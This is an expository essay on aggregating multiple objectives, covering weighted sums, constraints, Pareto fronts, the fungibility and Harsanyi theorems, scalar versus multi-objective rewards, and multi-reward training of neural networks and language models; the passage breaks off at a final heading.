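On an outward-curving front, a weighted sum can replace a minimum requirement. Let $V(t)$ be the highest first score available when the second score must be at least $t$. As the requirement rises, $V$ falls faster and faster, so a tangent to $V$ never goes below the curve. If the tangent at $t$ has slope $-\lambda$, then for any other requirement $t'$

$$V(t') + \lambda t' \le V(t) + \lambda t.$$

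So no option has a higher value of $f_1 + \lambda f_2$ than the one the requirement selects. The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* also calls it a shadow price because it gives the rate at which the best first score changes as the requirement changes. On the quarter circle, for example, requiring at least 0.6 on the second objective leaves a best first score of 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.75. Raising the requirement to 0.61 lowers the best first score by about 0.0076, close to the 0.0075 predicted from $\lambda$. Weights in the ratio 1 to 0.75 select the same point, (0.8, 0.6).

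The argument in the other direction works for a front of any shape. Suppose an option maximises $f_1 + \lambda f_2$ and exactly meets the requirement. Any other option that meets the requirement has at least as high a second score, so it can't have a higher first score without exceeding the maximum total. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, though it may not find one.

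On an inward stretch, a price cannot replace a requirement, because a line that touches $V$ there crosses the curve somewhere else. For example, a requirement of 3 selects C, but no price or set of weights does.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a continuous example, with costs of $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The aim is to minimise the first cost while keeping the second below a limit. The Pareto front is a quarter circle that bulges away from the point where both costs are zero. If the weight on the second cost is below 1, the weighted sum is lowest where the first cost is zero and the second is at its maximum, whatever the limit. If the weight is above 1, the sum is lowest where the second cost is zero and the first is at its maximum. Setting the weight to match the front's slope at the desired point doesn't help, because that point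 never minimises the weighted sum.

Whether a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists can also depend on how one writes the constraint. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* compares maximising $x$ subject to $\sqrt{x} = 2$ with maximising it subject to $x^2 = 16$. For $x \ge 0$, both constraints allow only $x = 4$, but a multiplier works only for the second. In the first, $x$ eventually outgrows any multiple of $\sqrt{x}$, so the Lagrangian has no maximum.

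Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights on this requirement, spanning six orders of magnitude, and none gave a result within a percentage point of 70%. The 14 lowest weights left the average at 54% or below, and the six highest raised it to 75% or more. They then used a method that raises the weight while the average is below the target and lowers it when the average is above. This method hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes and reached an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment is evidence that tuning a weight can be difficult, not that the front curves inward. They recommend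 explicit requirements for anything non-negotiable and fixed weights for softer preferences.

### Tossing a coin between the extremes

A fair coin toss between A and B averages (5, 5), as alternating between them does, and this beats C. Someone who wants at least 3 on the second objective could pick A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The average is then (7, 3), which meets the requirement and is 3 points higher than C on the first objective. But each toss still gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so no single toss achieves both objectives.

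Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the poorer site because it partly satisfies two clients who want different minerals, whereas a single coin toss between the other two sites would leave one client with nothing.

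If randomising is acceptable and only averages matter, a weighted sum can find all the options needed. Roijers and colleagues show that choosing at random between neighbouring options from this set matches or beats every other option on average. They also point out that randomising may be inappropriate in some cases, such as choosing a patient's treatment.

### Averaging first or judging each outcome

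Whether the coin toss is better than C depends on when one applies the rule. One can average the scores across the possible outcomes and apply the rule to those averages, or apply the rule to each possible outcome and average the results. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error on several rewards, call the first method "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns".

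| Rule | C | Coin toss, average first | Coin toss, outcome first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Product | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Worst shortfall from (10, 10), lower is better | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| At least 3 on the second objective | Met | Met | Fails half the time |

The two methods always agree for a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Under the other rules in the table, the coin toss is better than C if one averages the outcomes before applying the rule, and worse if one applies the rule to each outcome first.

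Roijers and colleagues recommend averaging first when the same person uses a policy many times and the results accumulate. Outcome-first evaluation is better when a policy runs only a few times or affects a different person each time. For example, a patient who has a treatment once gains nothing from a good average over other patients. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a case for averaging first, in which a company processes many videos and cares about average power use and speed.

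Mertens and colleagues add a third possibility, applying the rule at every step and adding up the results. This suits harms that depend on single events, such as collisions, where many light bumps do not amount to one severe crash. They argue that one problem can involve all three timescales, and give the example of three workers who share three tasks involving a toxic substance for 30 days. In their model, harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day or 400 in a month.

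They trained a separate scheduler for each way of applying the rule:

- The step-by-step scheduler tended to keep each worker on the task that matched their skill. By the model's dose formula, the most experienced worker then receives about 17.5 units a day, which is below the daily threshold, but about 525 over the month.
- The outcome-first scheduler rotated the workers and kept all three near 400 for the month, sometimes exceeding the daily threshold.
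- The average-first scheduler rotated the two more experienced workers to keep them under the monthly threshold, at the expense of the third.

A fourth scheduler, which multiplied all three evaluations together, gave the least experienced worker the most toxic task even more often. Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. Each scheduler used a different learning algorithm and was run only three times, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms.

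### Choices that add up over time

Without a constant exchange rate, it is also harder to split a large decision into smaller ones. Suppose someone chooses among A, B and C twice and the scores add up. If they apply the product rule to each choice separately, they pick C both times, for a total of (8, 8) and a product of 64. Choosing A once and B once gives (10, 10) and a product of 100. With a weighted sum, making the best choice each time always gives the best total.

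Most reinforcement learning methods depend on splitting decisions in this way. They use the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that many of these methods can't use outcome-first evaluation with a non-linear rule, because the value of the total is then not the sum of the values of its parts.

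The best next step can also depend on what has already happened. Roijers and colleagues consider an agent whose final result is the lower of its two total scores. It has one choice left, which is to add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should add (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has (5, 0), it should add (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because adding (4, 4) would give (9, 4), where the lower score is 4. The agent therefore has to keep track of its scores so far, which would make no difference to this choice under a weighted sum.

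## Whether several values must be reduced to one objective

Other rules can select compromises that no weighted sum reaches, so someone with several values might doubt that they need a weighted sum, or any single objective. The economist Michael Jensen argued that nobody can act purposefully without a single objective. His argument has a gap, but a theorem about policies that one can mix at random gives a better reason to use a weighted sum.

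### Jensen's argument for a single objective

Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, was arguing against stakeholder theory, the view that managers should weigh the interests of everyone with a stake in the firm, including employees, customers and local communities. The argument has four steps:

1. It is logically impossible to maximise two conflicting objectives at once.
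2. Acting with a purpose requires a way to tell which options are better, that is, a ranking.
3. A ranking requires an objective that gives each option a single number.
4. Social welfare is highest when every firm maximises its total market value, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities (effects on outsiders that prices leave out).

Jensen concludes that managers should maximise the long-run value of the firm. They should still consider employees and customers, but should decide every trade-off between those groups' interests by its effect on long-run value. Jensen argues that without a single measure like this, managers cannot make purposeful decisions and nobody can hold them to account.

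The first step is true of any two objectives that conflict, such as speed and range among the four vehicle designs. The fourth is a claim about economics, and many real markets do not meet its conditions. The case for only one objective depends on the two middle steps, which Jensen treats as one when he says that purposeful behaviour requires a "single-valued objective function".

### From a ranking to a single number

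Phil Price made a similar claim on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. Suppose one phone is fast and has good battery life but is expensive, another is fast and cheap but has poor battery life, and a third is cheap and has good battery life but is slow. Price argued that anyone who wants the best of the three has to put them all on one scale of preference.

Commenters pointed out that choosing a favourite requires less than that. Someone who prefers A to each of B, C and D can choose A even if they also prefer B to C, C to D and D to B. Some complete rankings also can't be represented on a numerical scale. Strict priority between two scores is an example if both can take any value between 0 and 1. Each value of the first score would need a separate stretch of the number line, and there are too many values to fit.

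If the list of options is finite, anyone with a complete and consistent ranking can number the options from worst to best. These numbers only record the ranking, and they need not be a weighted sum or market value. For example, a manager who maximises the product of profit and employee welfare has a single-valued objective but still serves two aims. Jensen's third step is therefore nearly true if "an objective" means any function that reproduces the ranking, but on that reading it is no reason to drop employee welfare.

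*Maximization, Incomparability, and Managerial Choice* (2007) replies to Jensen along these lines. It accepts that a justified choice must be at least as good as the alternatives, but argues that managers can meet this standard while respecting values other than market value. They can add constraints and priorities, for example by maximising market value among the plans that meet a safety standard. They can also allow for "clumpy" values, which sort options into broad grades. If two plans both count as safe, a slight difference in risk does not matter, and managers can choose the one with the higher market value.

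Some people may have no ranking between certain options. A buyer who cannot compare P at (9, 2) with S at (2, 9) can still defend choosing P, since nothing available is better. But a series of such choices can leave the buyer worse off. They might swap P for S, and later swap S for a slightly slower version of P at (8, 2). They never swapped for something they considered worse, but they end up with a vehicle that P dominates. Avoiding this requires some consistency across choices.

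Other critics reject a single score more thoroughly. In 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American firms signed a statement committing them to all their stakeholders. Rogge (2020), in *Bringing Corporate Governance Down to Earth*, defends this approach using Amartya Sen's distinction between culmination outcomes, which are end results alone, and comprehensive outcomes, which include how those results came about. Rogge argues that managers cannot follow a rule to maximise, because they almost never face a decision with a clear maximum free of politics and ethics, and that they should consult a "dashboard of indicators" instead.

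A dashboard can show trade-offs that market value alone does not show, but it does not determine how to make them. Jensen criticised stakeholder theory for the same reason, though he goes too far in saying that managers without a single score are unaccountable. A board can check whether a manager met a minimum standard on wages or safety about as easily as it can check the share price.

### The fungibility theorem

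A stronger argument for fixed exchange rates is that someone who uses two different rates for the same two goods could have more of one without losing any of the other. Suppose a hospital spends 3 million euros on a measure that saves one life, but refuses to spend 1 million on another that would also save one. If it funded the second measure instead of the first, it would save just as many lives and keep 2 million euros.

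Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, presents a general version of this argument and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. A policy here is a complete plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. Let $v_i(p)$ be the expected score of policy $p$ on value $i$. The theorem assumes that for any two policies $p$ and $q$, and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, there is a policy $r$ such that

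$$v_i(r) = \alpha v_i(p) + (1-\alpha) v_i(q) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A biased coin is enough to produce $r$. As Critch (2017) specifies in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which relies on the same assumption, the agent randomises once at the start and then keeps to whichever policy came up. Under this assumption, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

$$c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_n v_n$$

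for some weights that are not negative and not all zero. The proof is short. Mixing two policies can produce any point on the straight line between their expected scores, so the attainable set is convex. The supporting-hyperplane theorem then supplies the weights, as it did for outward-curving fronts.

Mixing removes the compromise C at (4, 4) from the Pareto front, because a coin toss between A and B has better average scores. The theorem implies that if someone's policy doesn't maximise any weighted sum of their values, another policy would give them more of at least one value and no less of any other.

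Nisan contrasts the fungibility theorem with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Someone who violates the conditions may see no reason to start obeying them. For example, a child might prefer being an astronaut to being a mermaid, being a dinosaur to being an astronaut, and being a mermaid to being a dinosaur. Any utility function will contradict at least one of these preferences. The fungibility theorem gives people who don't yet maximise anything a reason to start, because they can get more of what they already value.

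That reason applies only to suitable weights. One commenter imagined ten values and three outcomes. The first outcome scores 100 on one value and 0 on the rest, the second scores 99.99 on that value and 50 on the rest, and the third scores 99.98 and 45. The second beats the third on every value, so only the first two are Pareto optimal, but most people would still choose the third over the first. Someone with a reasonable but imperfect policy could therefore do worse by switching to a weighted sum with bad weights.

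### When expected scores leave something out

The theorem assumes that a person cares only about the expected score on each value. Another commenter on *A fungibility theorem* described someone who needs both food and water to survive. They can have 100 units of each and live for about 100 days, or 1,000 units of one and none of the other and live for about a day. A coin toss between only food and only water gives an average of 500 units of each, which is better than 100 on both scores, but the person would be foolish to accept it.

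Others replied that food and water are only means to survival, so the theorem should be applied to days survived. That removes the counterexample, but it shows how much the result depends on which values are chosen. Suppose the number of days someone survives equals their units of food multiplied by their units of water. If they are certain to have 3 units of water, they want the highest expected amount of food. But a coin toss between 10 units of each and nothing gives an expected survival of 50 days, while a coin toss between 10 units of food alone and 10 units of water alone gives zero. Both gambles have the same expected amounts of food and water. The theorem therefore does not apply to aims that are valuable only in combination, and some people may think of happiness and fairness in this way.

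Wei Dai, another commenter, raised fairness as a separate problem. Suppose a parent has one sweet left and two children, and would rather toss a coin than choose either child. If the parent's utility depends only on who gets the sweet, the expected utility of the toss is an average of the utilities of the two outcomes, so it cannot be higher than both. One can instead count "Alice gets it after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Alice gets it because her parent chose her". But then randomising changes the scores, which the theorem does not allow. Nisan agreed that the theorem needs a source of randomness that the values do not depend on.

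Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, show how hard it is to avoid a weighted sum even without assuming expected utility. Picture a table of payments with a row for each possible state of the world and a column for each date. Suppose someone's ranking of such tables is complete, transitive and continuous, and that a table always gets better when any of the following happens:

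- One payment in it increases.
- A preferred column replaces one of its columns.
- A preferred row replaces one of its rows.

Li and colleagues prove that the ranking must then come from a weighted sum over all the cells, with each payment first converted into utility by the same increasing function, even though none of the conditions involves addition.

The columns can stand for people or values instead of dates. The result then explains the earlier disagreement about whether a coin toss between A and B is better than C under the product rule. C is better in every row and the coin toss is better in every column, so no ranking can respect both comparisons. Someone who rejects the weighted sum has to give up one of the two principles, and Li and colleagues argue that no compromise is possible.

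Li and colleagues apply this to two objections to adding up people's welfare. Peter Diamond's objection is about fairness in people's chances, as in the case of the sweet, and John Broome's is about fairness in the final results. Li and colleagues find Broome's more convincing, other things being equal.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the complete class theorem

John Harsanyi proved a related theorem in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a version that covers both the members of a group and the competing aims of one person. It assumes that each member's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. If $V_i$ is the expected utility of member $i$ and $V$ that of the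 group, then

$$V(p) = k + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

for every lottery $p$, where $k$ is a constant and the weights are the same for all lotteries.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) illustrate the proof with four options, a, b, c and d. Suppose every member's utility for d equals their utility for a plus their utility for b minus their utility for c. Every member is then indifferent between a fair coin toss over a and b and a fair coin toss over c and d. The group must be indifferent too, so its utility for d follows the same formula. The group's utilities therefore satisfy every linear relation that all the members' utilities share, which is possible only if the group's utilities are a linear combination of the members' utilities.

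The conditions so far allow negative weights. Pitis allows them on purpose, so that a group can give a sociopath's wishes negative weight. All the weights become positive under a stronger condition, which requires the group to prefer an option if some members prefer it and none object.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group maximises expected utility, which someone who doubts the need for a single objective might deny. The fungibility theorem doesn't need this assumption, but its conclusion is weaker because it gives weights only for one Pareto-optimal policy in one set of policies, whereas Harsanyi's weights apply to every set of policies.

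Neither theorem determines the weights, and the choice of weights can change which option comes out ahead. Peitler and Schlag give the example of a monopolist who charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. With the single price, consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) would fall from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rise from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults. The total in dollars is higher with the single price. But if each group's surplus is first divided by the most that group could get, the students' share falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults' share rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices then come out ahead.

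The complete class theorem in statistics uses the same geometry, with possible states of the world in place of values. Statisticians call a decision rule admissible if it is Pareto optimal across the states. If there are finitely many states and one can mix rules at random, every admissible rule maximises some weighted sum of its scores across the states. The weights can be scaled to add up to 1 and treated as probabilities, so the rule has the highest expected score for someone with those beliefs.

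As at the end of the quarter circle, some weights may have to be zero. Suppose someone forecasts that a coin has no chance of landing heads, and their penalty is the square of the error. The forecast is admissible, because every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But it is the best forecast only for someone who is certain of tails, and so gives heads zero weight. abramdemski had published a proof that overlooked such cases, and accepted the correction when a commenter raised one.

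### When the menu changes

Wei Dai's main objection to the fungibility theorem was that the weights may depend on which options are available. A rule can always pick a Pareto-optimal option without maximising the same weighted sum every time. Wei Dai's example was the Nash bargaining rule, which applies the product rule to each party's gain over what they would get without an agreement.

Suppose both parties get zero without an agreement. If the available options lie on the line $x + y = 10$, the rule picks (5, 5). A weighted sum can select this point only with weights of 1:1. If the options lie on $x + 2y = 10$, gaining one unit of $y$ means giving up two units of $x$, and the rule picks (5, 2.5). A weighted sum can select that point only with weights of 1:2. The table shows what fixed weights would select.

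| Rule | Menu $x + y = 10$ | Menu $x + 2y = 10$ | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash rule on each menu | (5, 5) | (5, 2.5) | (5, 3.75) |
| Weights 1:1 | Every point ties | (10, 0) | From (5, 5) to (10, 0) |
| Weights 2:3 | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Weights 1:2 | (0, 10) | Every point ties | From (0, 7.5) to (5, 5) |

No fixed weights reproduce both of the Nash rule's choices, and this does not depend on the ties. If the menus are the curves $x^2 + y^2 = 50$ and $x^2 + 4y^2 = 50$, the Nash rule picks the same two points. Each is now the only point on its curve that maximises the weighted sum for some weights, but the two points need different weights. Weights of 1:1 pick the first point, but they pick about (6.3, 1.6) from the second curve instead of (5, 2.5).

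Peitler and Schlag prove that the Nash rule has a similar problem even with a single menu. On $x + y = 10$ it picks only (5, 5), which is also the average of a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Someone who follows the rule must therefore prefer the coin toss to either of its results. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, preferring a coin toss to one of its two results means preferring the other result to that one. The person would then have to prefer each result to the other, which is impossible.

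Nisan replied that someone who does not yet know which menu they will face can choose a policy for all of them in advance. The last column of the table shows why this matters. If the menus are equally likely, applying the Nash rule to each gives an average of (5, 3.75). Taking (0, 10) from the first menu and (10, 0) from the second gives (5, 5), which is better on $y$ and no worse on $x$. Like the hospital, the Nash rule uses two exchange rates and misses this improvement. When applied once to the averages, the rule selects (5, 5).

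Wei Dai replied that the weights now depend on beliefs about the menus. Applying the product rule to the averages gives weights of 1:1 if the first menu has a 90% chance, and 1:2 if it has a 10% chance. Suppose someone thought yesterday that the first menu was 90% likely, and learns today that they face the second. They should take (10, 0) if they use yesterday's beliefs, but if they use today's, they are certain of the second menu and the product rule gives (5, 2.5) as before. Nisan added a note to the post conceding that it is unclear which beliefs to use.

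Choosing in advance is most attractive to someone who will face many menus and can keep to a plan. Someone who faces only one menu, and cares about both values, may see little point in taking (10, 0) for the sake of a menu that never came up.

Wei Dai also argued that the weights may not help in making a decision, because finding them might require making it first. One might have to work out the Pareto front, use a bargaining rule to pick a point on it, and read the weights off the slope there. Maximising the weighted sum would then only repeat that choice. Nisan accepted that an agent whose policy maximises a weighted sum need not calculate one.

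It is also debatable whether weights should stay the same across menus. Peitler and Schlag repeat an example from Sen, in which a guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. They propose two rules that rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and add up the results. One rescales over the options on the menu and the other over everything that could be on a menu. The menu-based rule gives weights of 1:1 on Wei Dai's first menu and 1:2 on the second. They recommend it for bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties can achieve. For policymakers, who often decide on one proposal after another, they recommend the rule with fixed weights because it keeps those decisions consistent.

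### Parties with different beliefs

The weights can also shift when the parties disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

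If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot carry out this policy. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, halves the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3. The cake's colour can affect the robot's choice only when two options tie, and Critch and Russell show that even then either Alice or Bob has an expected utility of no more than 20.

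They prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The weighted total is then 27 for giving Alice the whole cake, 20 for halving it, and 3 for giving it all to Bob. The calculation resembles Bayesian updating of beliefs, but it changes how much each party's interests count.

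The fungibility theorem still holds in this example. Seen from the start, the bet maximises an equally weighted sum of what Alice expects by her beliefs and what Bob expects by his. The weights shift only when one looks at each decision separately. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never shift, and the result would be Harsanyi's weighted sum.

It is less clear that the robot should settle such bets. Whatever the colour, the bet gives a total utility of 30, while halving the cake gives 40. Both parties expect to gain from the bet only because their beliefs contradict each other. Pitis objects that the later version of the result, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), is worse for the group when the agent knows more than the people it serves. For instance, if the robot has good evidence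 that Alice is right, Bob's expected utility by the robot's estimate is only 3, not 27. Pitis suggests trying to bring the parties' probabilities together first.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) presents a more recent impossibility result in which shared beliefs are also central. It adds to the usual Pareto requirement the condition that society may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does too. Under both conditions, society can respect everyone's preferences only if all members hold the same single set of probabilities.

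### Whether a single reward number is enough

Weights can shift when delay reduces some values faster than others, even when everyone agrees on the facts. In Pitis's example, a person can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, but each day of delay halves the value of play and reduces the value of work by only a tenth.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
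| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so they put off work again and end up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans. To keep to the original plan, they would have to multiply the weight of play relative to work by 5/9 each day.

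This matters in reinforcement learning, where an agent usually receives a reward that depends only on its current situation and action. Pitis proves that if objectives can have different discount rates, no such reward can combine them while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions and keeping the agent to its plans. However, a single reward does work if the agent keeps track of only one extra number for each objective.

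Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton began a broader dispute about single rewards with *Reward is Enough* (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise the reward an agent receives. This reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, but they argue that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a liking or dislike of risk. They regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

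Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising a scalar reward can account for some abilities, such as imitation and the acquisition of knowledge. They make four main claims against it:

- A weighted sum cannot reach inward stretches of the front, and no single number can represent some preferences, such as strict priority.
- An agent that receives only the total cannot adapt quickly when the importance of the objectives changes.
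- Scalar rewards are the special case, because a single number is a list of rewards with one entry.
- Even if scalar rewards could produce human-level general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable.

Part of the first claim applies only to weighted sums, not to all scalar rewards. If an agent chooses once among A, B and C and its reward is the product of the two scores, then C is the best choice, even though the reward is a single number. If the scores accumulate over many steps, the agent also has to track its running totals. Strict priority of one score over the other is an exception, because no scalar reward can represent it, but only if the scores are continuous.

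The claim about adapting is harder to answer. At equal weights, A and B both bring a reward of 5. If the first objective becomes more important, an agent that has seen only these rewards cannot tell which option to prefer. An agent that has seen (10, 0) and (0, 10) can switch at once. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the car needs a new reward and more training. A car that had learned about each objective separately could change the weights and immediately follow a suitable policy. But this is an argument about what the agent should learn, and the car may still be maximising one weighted sum at any given moment.

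The safety claim depends on which objectives the designers include. A list of separate rewards that left out an attribute would protect that attribute no better than the incomplete proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Separate rewards could still make bad trade-offs easier to notice and correct.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and respond to several chemical signals, which the paper says cannot be reduced to a single objective. But it also describes evolution as optimising only reproductive fitness, which would mean that selection for a single objective produced animals that pursue many.

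## What happens when neural networks are trained on several objectives

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce a loss (a measure of error) or raise a reward. To train one network on several tasks, engineers usually give each task a fixed weight and train on the weighted sum of the losses or rewards. Training may not reach the best value of this sum, so a poor result can come from the weights, the shape of the Pareto front or the training itself.

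### Whether fixed weights are enough

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to fixed weights. Some adjust the weights during training, and others change a training step when two tasks pull the parameters in opposite directions. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether such methods give better trade-offs. They trained one network to translate English into both French and Chinese, using 41 million examples for French and 26 million for Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which in effect varied the weight on French, and the results formed a trade-off curve. They then trained the same network for the same number of steps with each of five specialised methods.

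Every method ended at a point on the curve that fixed weights had produced. In most runs, the methods barely changed their weights during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. The result was the same when German replaced Chinese.

Romanian, with only 610,000 examples, gave a different result. There was still a trade-off between French and Romanian on the training data, but a single network was best at both on new text. It was trained with fixed sampling rates close to 30% and 70%. The specialised methods settled on nearly equal weights and translated new text worse, apparently because they did too little to prevent overfitting on the small Romanian data set. Whether two objectives conflict can therefore depend on whether the network is tested on its training examples or on new ones.

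Xin and colleagues attribute the gains that earlier studies reported for specialised methods to poorly tuned baselines. Researchers often try only a few learning rates, which set the size of each training step. When Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates, the standard deviation in the best score from the choice of rates was six to seven times as large as that from rerunning the training. Kurin and colleagues also found in 2022 that equal fixed weights could match the specialised methods, provided the network was carefully regularised to prevent overfitting.

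The specialised methods also need more computation. Calculating a separate step for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the extra computation to train a network with four times as many layers improved the whole trade-off curve, which none of the specialised methods did.

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied linear networks in which tasks share one layer and each has its own output. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best score at once. The front is then a single point, which any positive weights select. In a narrower network the tasks compete, and the attainable set consists of several curved surfaces. These surfaces can form a valley where they meet, and the valley contains unsupported compromises.

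For example, suppose three tasks share a single unit, and their best possible predictions have equal variance and a correlation of −0.25 between each pair. A task's score is the share of that variance which the network captures. One setting of the unit scores 0.36 on all three tasks and is Pareto optimal. Three other settings each score 0.83 on a different task and 0.21 on the other two. Each task's average score across these three settings is 0.42, so for any choice of weights, at least one of them has a higher weighted sum than the balanced setting.

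A negative correlation between two tasks does no harm by itself, because an output can reverse the sign of the shared unit. But no set of reversals makes all three correlations in the example positive. Hu and colleagues prove that with one shared unit, the whole Pareto front lies on a single surface exactly when reversals can remove every negative correlation.

The two papers are compatible. Hu and colleagues show that weighted sums can miss compromises when a network is too narrow for its tasks, while Xin and colleagues found that specialised methods gained nothing in the networks they tested. Width explains only part of the difference, because the translation networks were not wide enough to remove the trade-off. The number of tasks also matters. With two tasks in the linear model, one reversal is always enough, and the front is either an arc of an ellipse or a straight line. Each translation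 network had only two tasks, so the front would have had no valley even in the linear model. In experiments on real data, Hu and colleagues also report that specialised methods showed potential for finding balanced solutions that weighted sums missed.

### Several rewards for one language model

The same dispute has come up again in the training of language models, where a designer may want answers that are correct, short and in the right format. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question. For each answer, it adds up the weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

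Let $z_{kj}$ be answer $j$'s score on reward $k$, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. If reward $k$ has weight $w_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within the group, and the summed reward has standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sigma}\, z_{kj}.$$

A reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation across the group of answers. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct and 95% have the right format, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.22, so correctness has 2.3 times as much influence as format at equal weights. If all the answers get the same score on a reward, that reward has no influence, whatever its weight.

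Giving more influence to rewards that vary more is often reasonable, because a reward that doesn't vary gives no information about which answer to prefer, but it can cause trouble when the variation is mostly noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four answers. On a reward that the model has almost mastered, the first answer happens to score 0.03 below average, the second 0.03 above, and the other two exactly average. On a reward that the model has only begun to learn, the first answer scores 0.04 and the others zero. After the rewards are summed and normalised, the advantages are 0, 1.63, −0.82 and −0.82, so the first answer gets no credit for being the only one to score above zero on the new reward.

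A method called GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them up. In this example it gives the first answer a total of 0.32 and the second 0.84, so the first now gets some credit but still ranks below the second. Separate normalisation removes the effect of spread, which inflates tiny differences on the reward the model has nearly mastered. Training also no longer follows one fixed weighted sum, because the relative weights of the raw rewards change with their spread from group to group.

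The evidence for separate normalisation is modest. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models to turn questions into database queries, with rewards for format, running without an error and returning the right result. GDPO raised average accuracy over GRPO from 65.4% to 67.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 70.9% to 71.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. When He and colleagues trained models to call software tools, GDPO lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.3% to 35.6%.

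### When a larger weight doesn't raise its score

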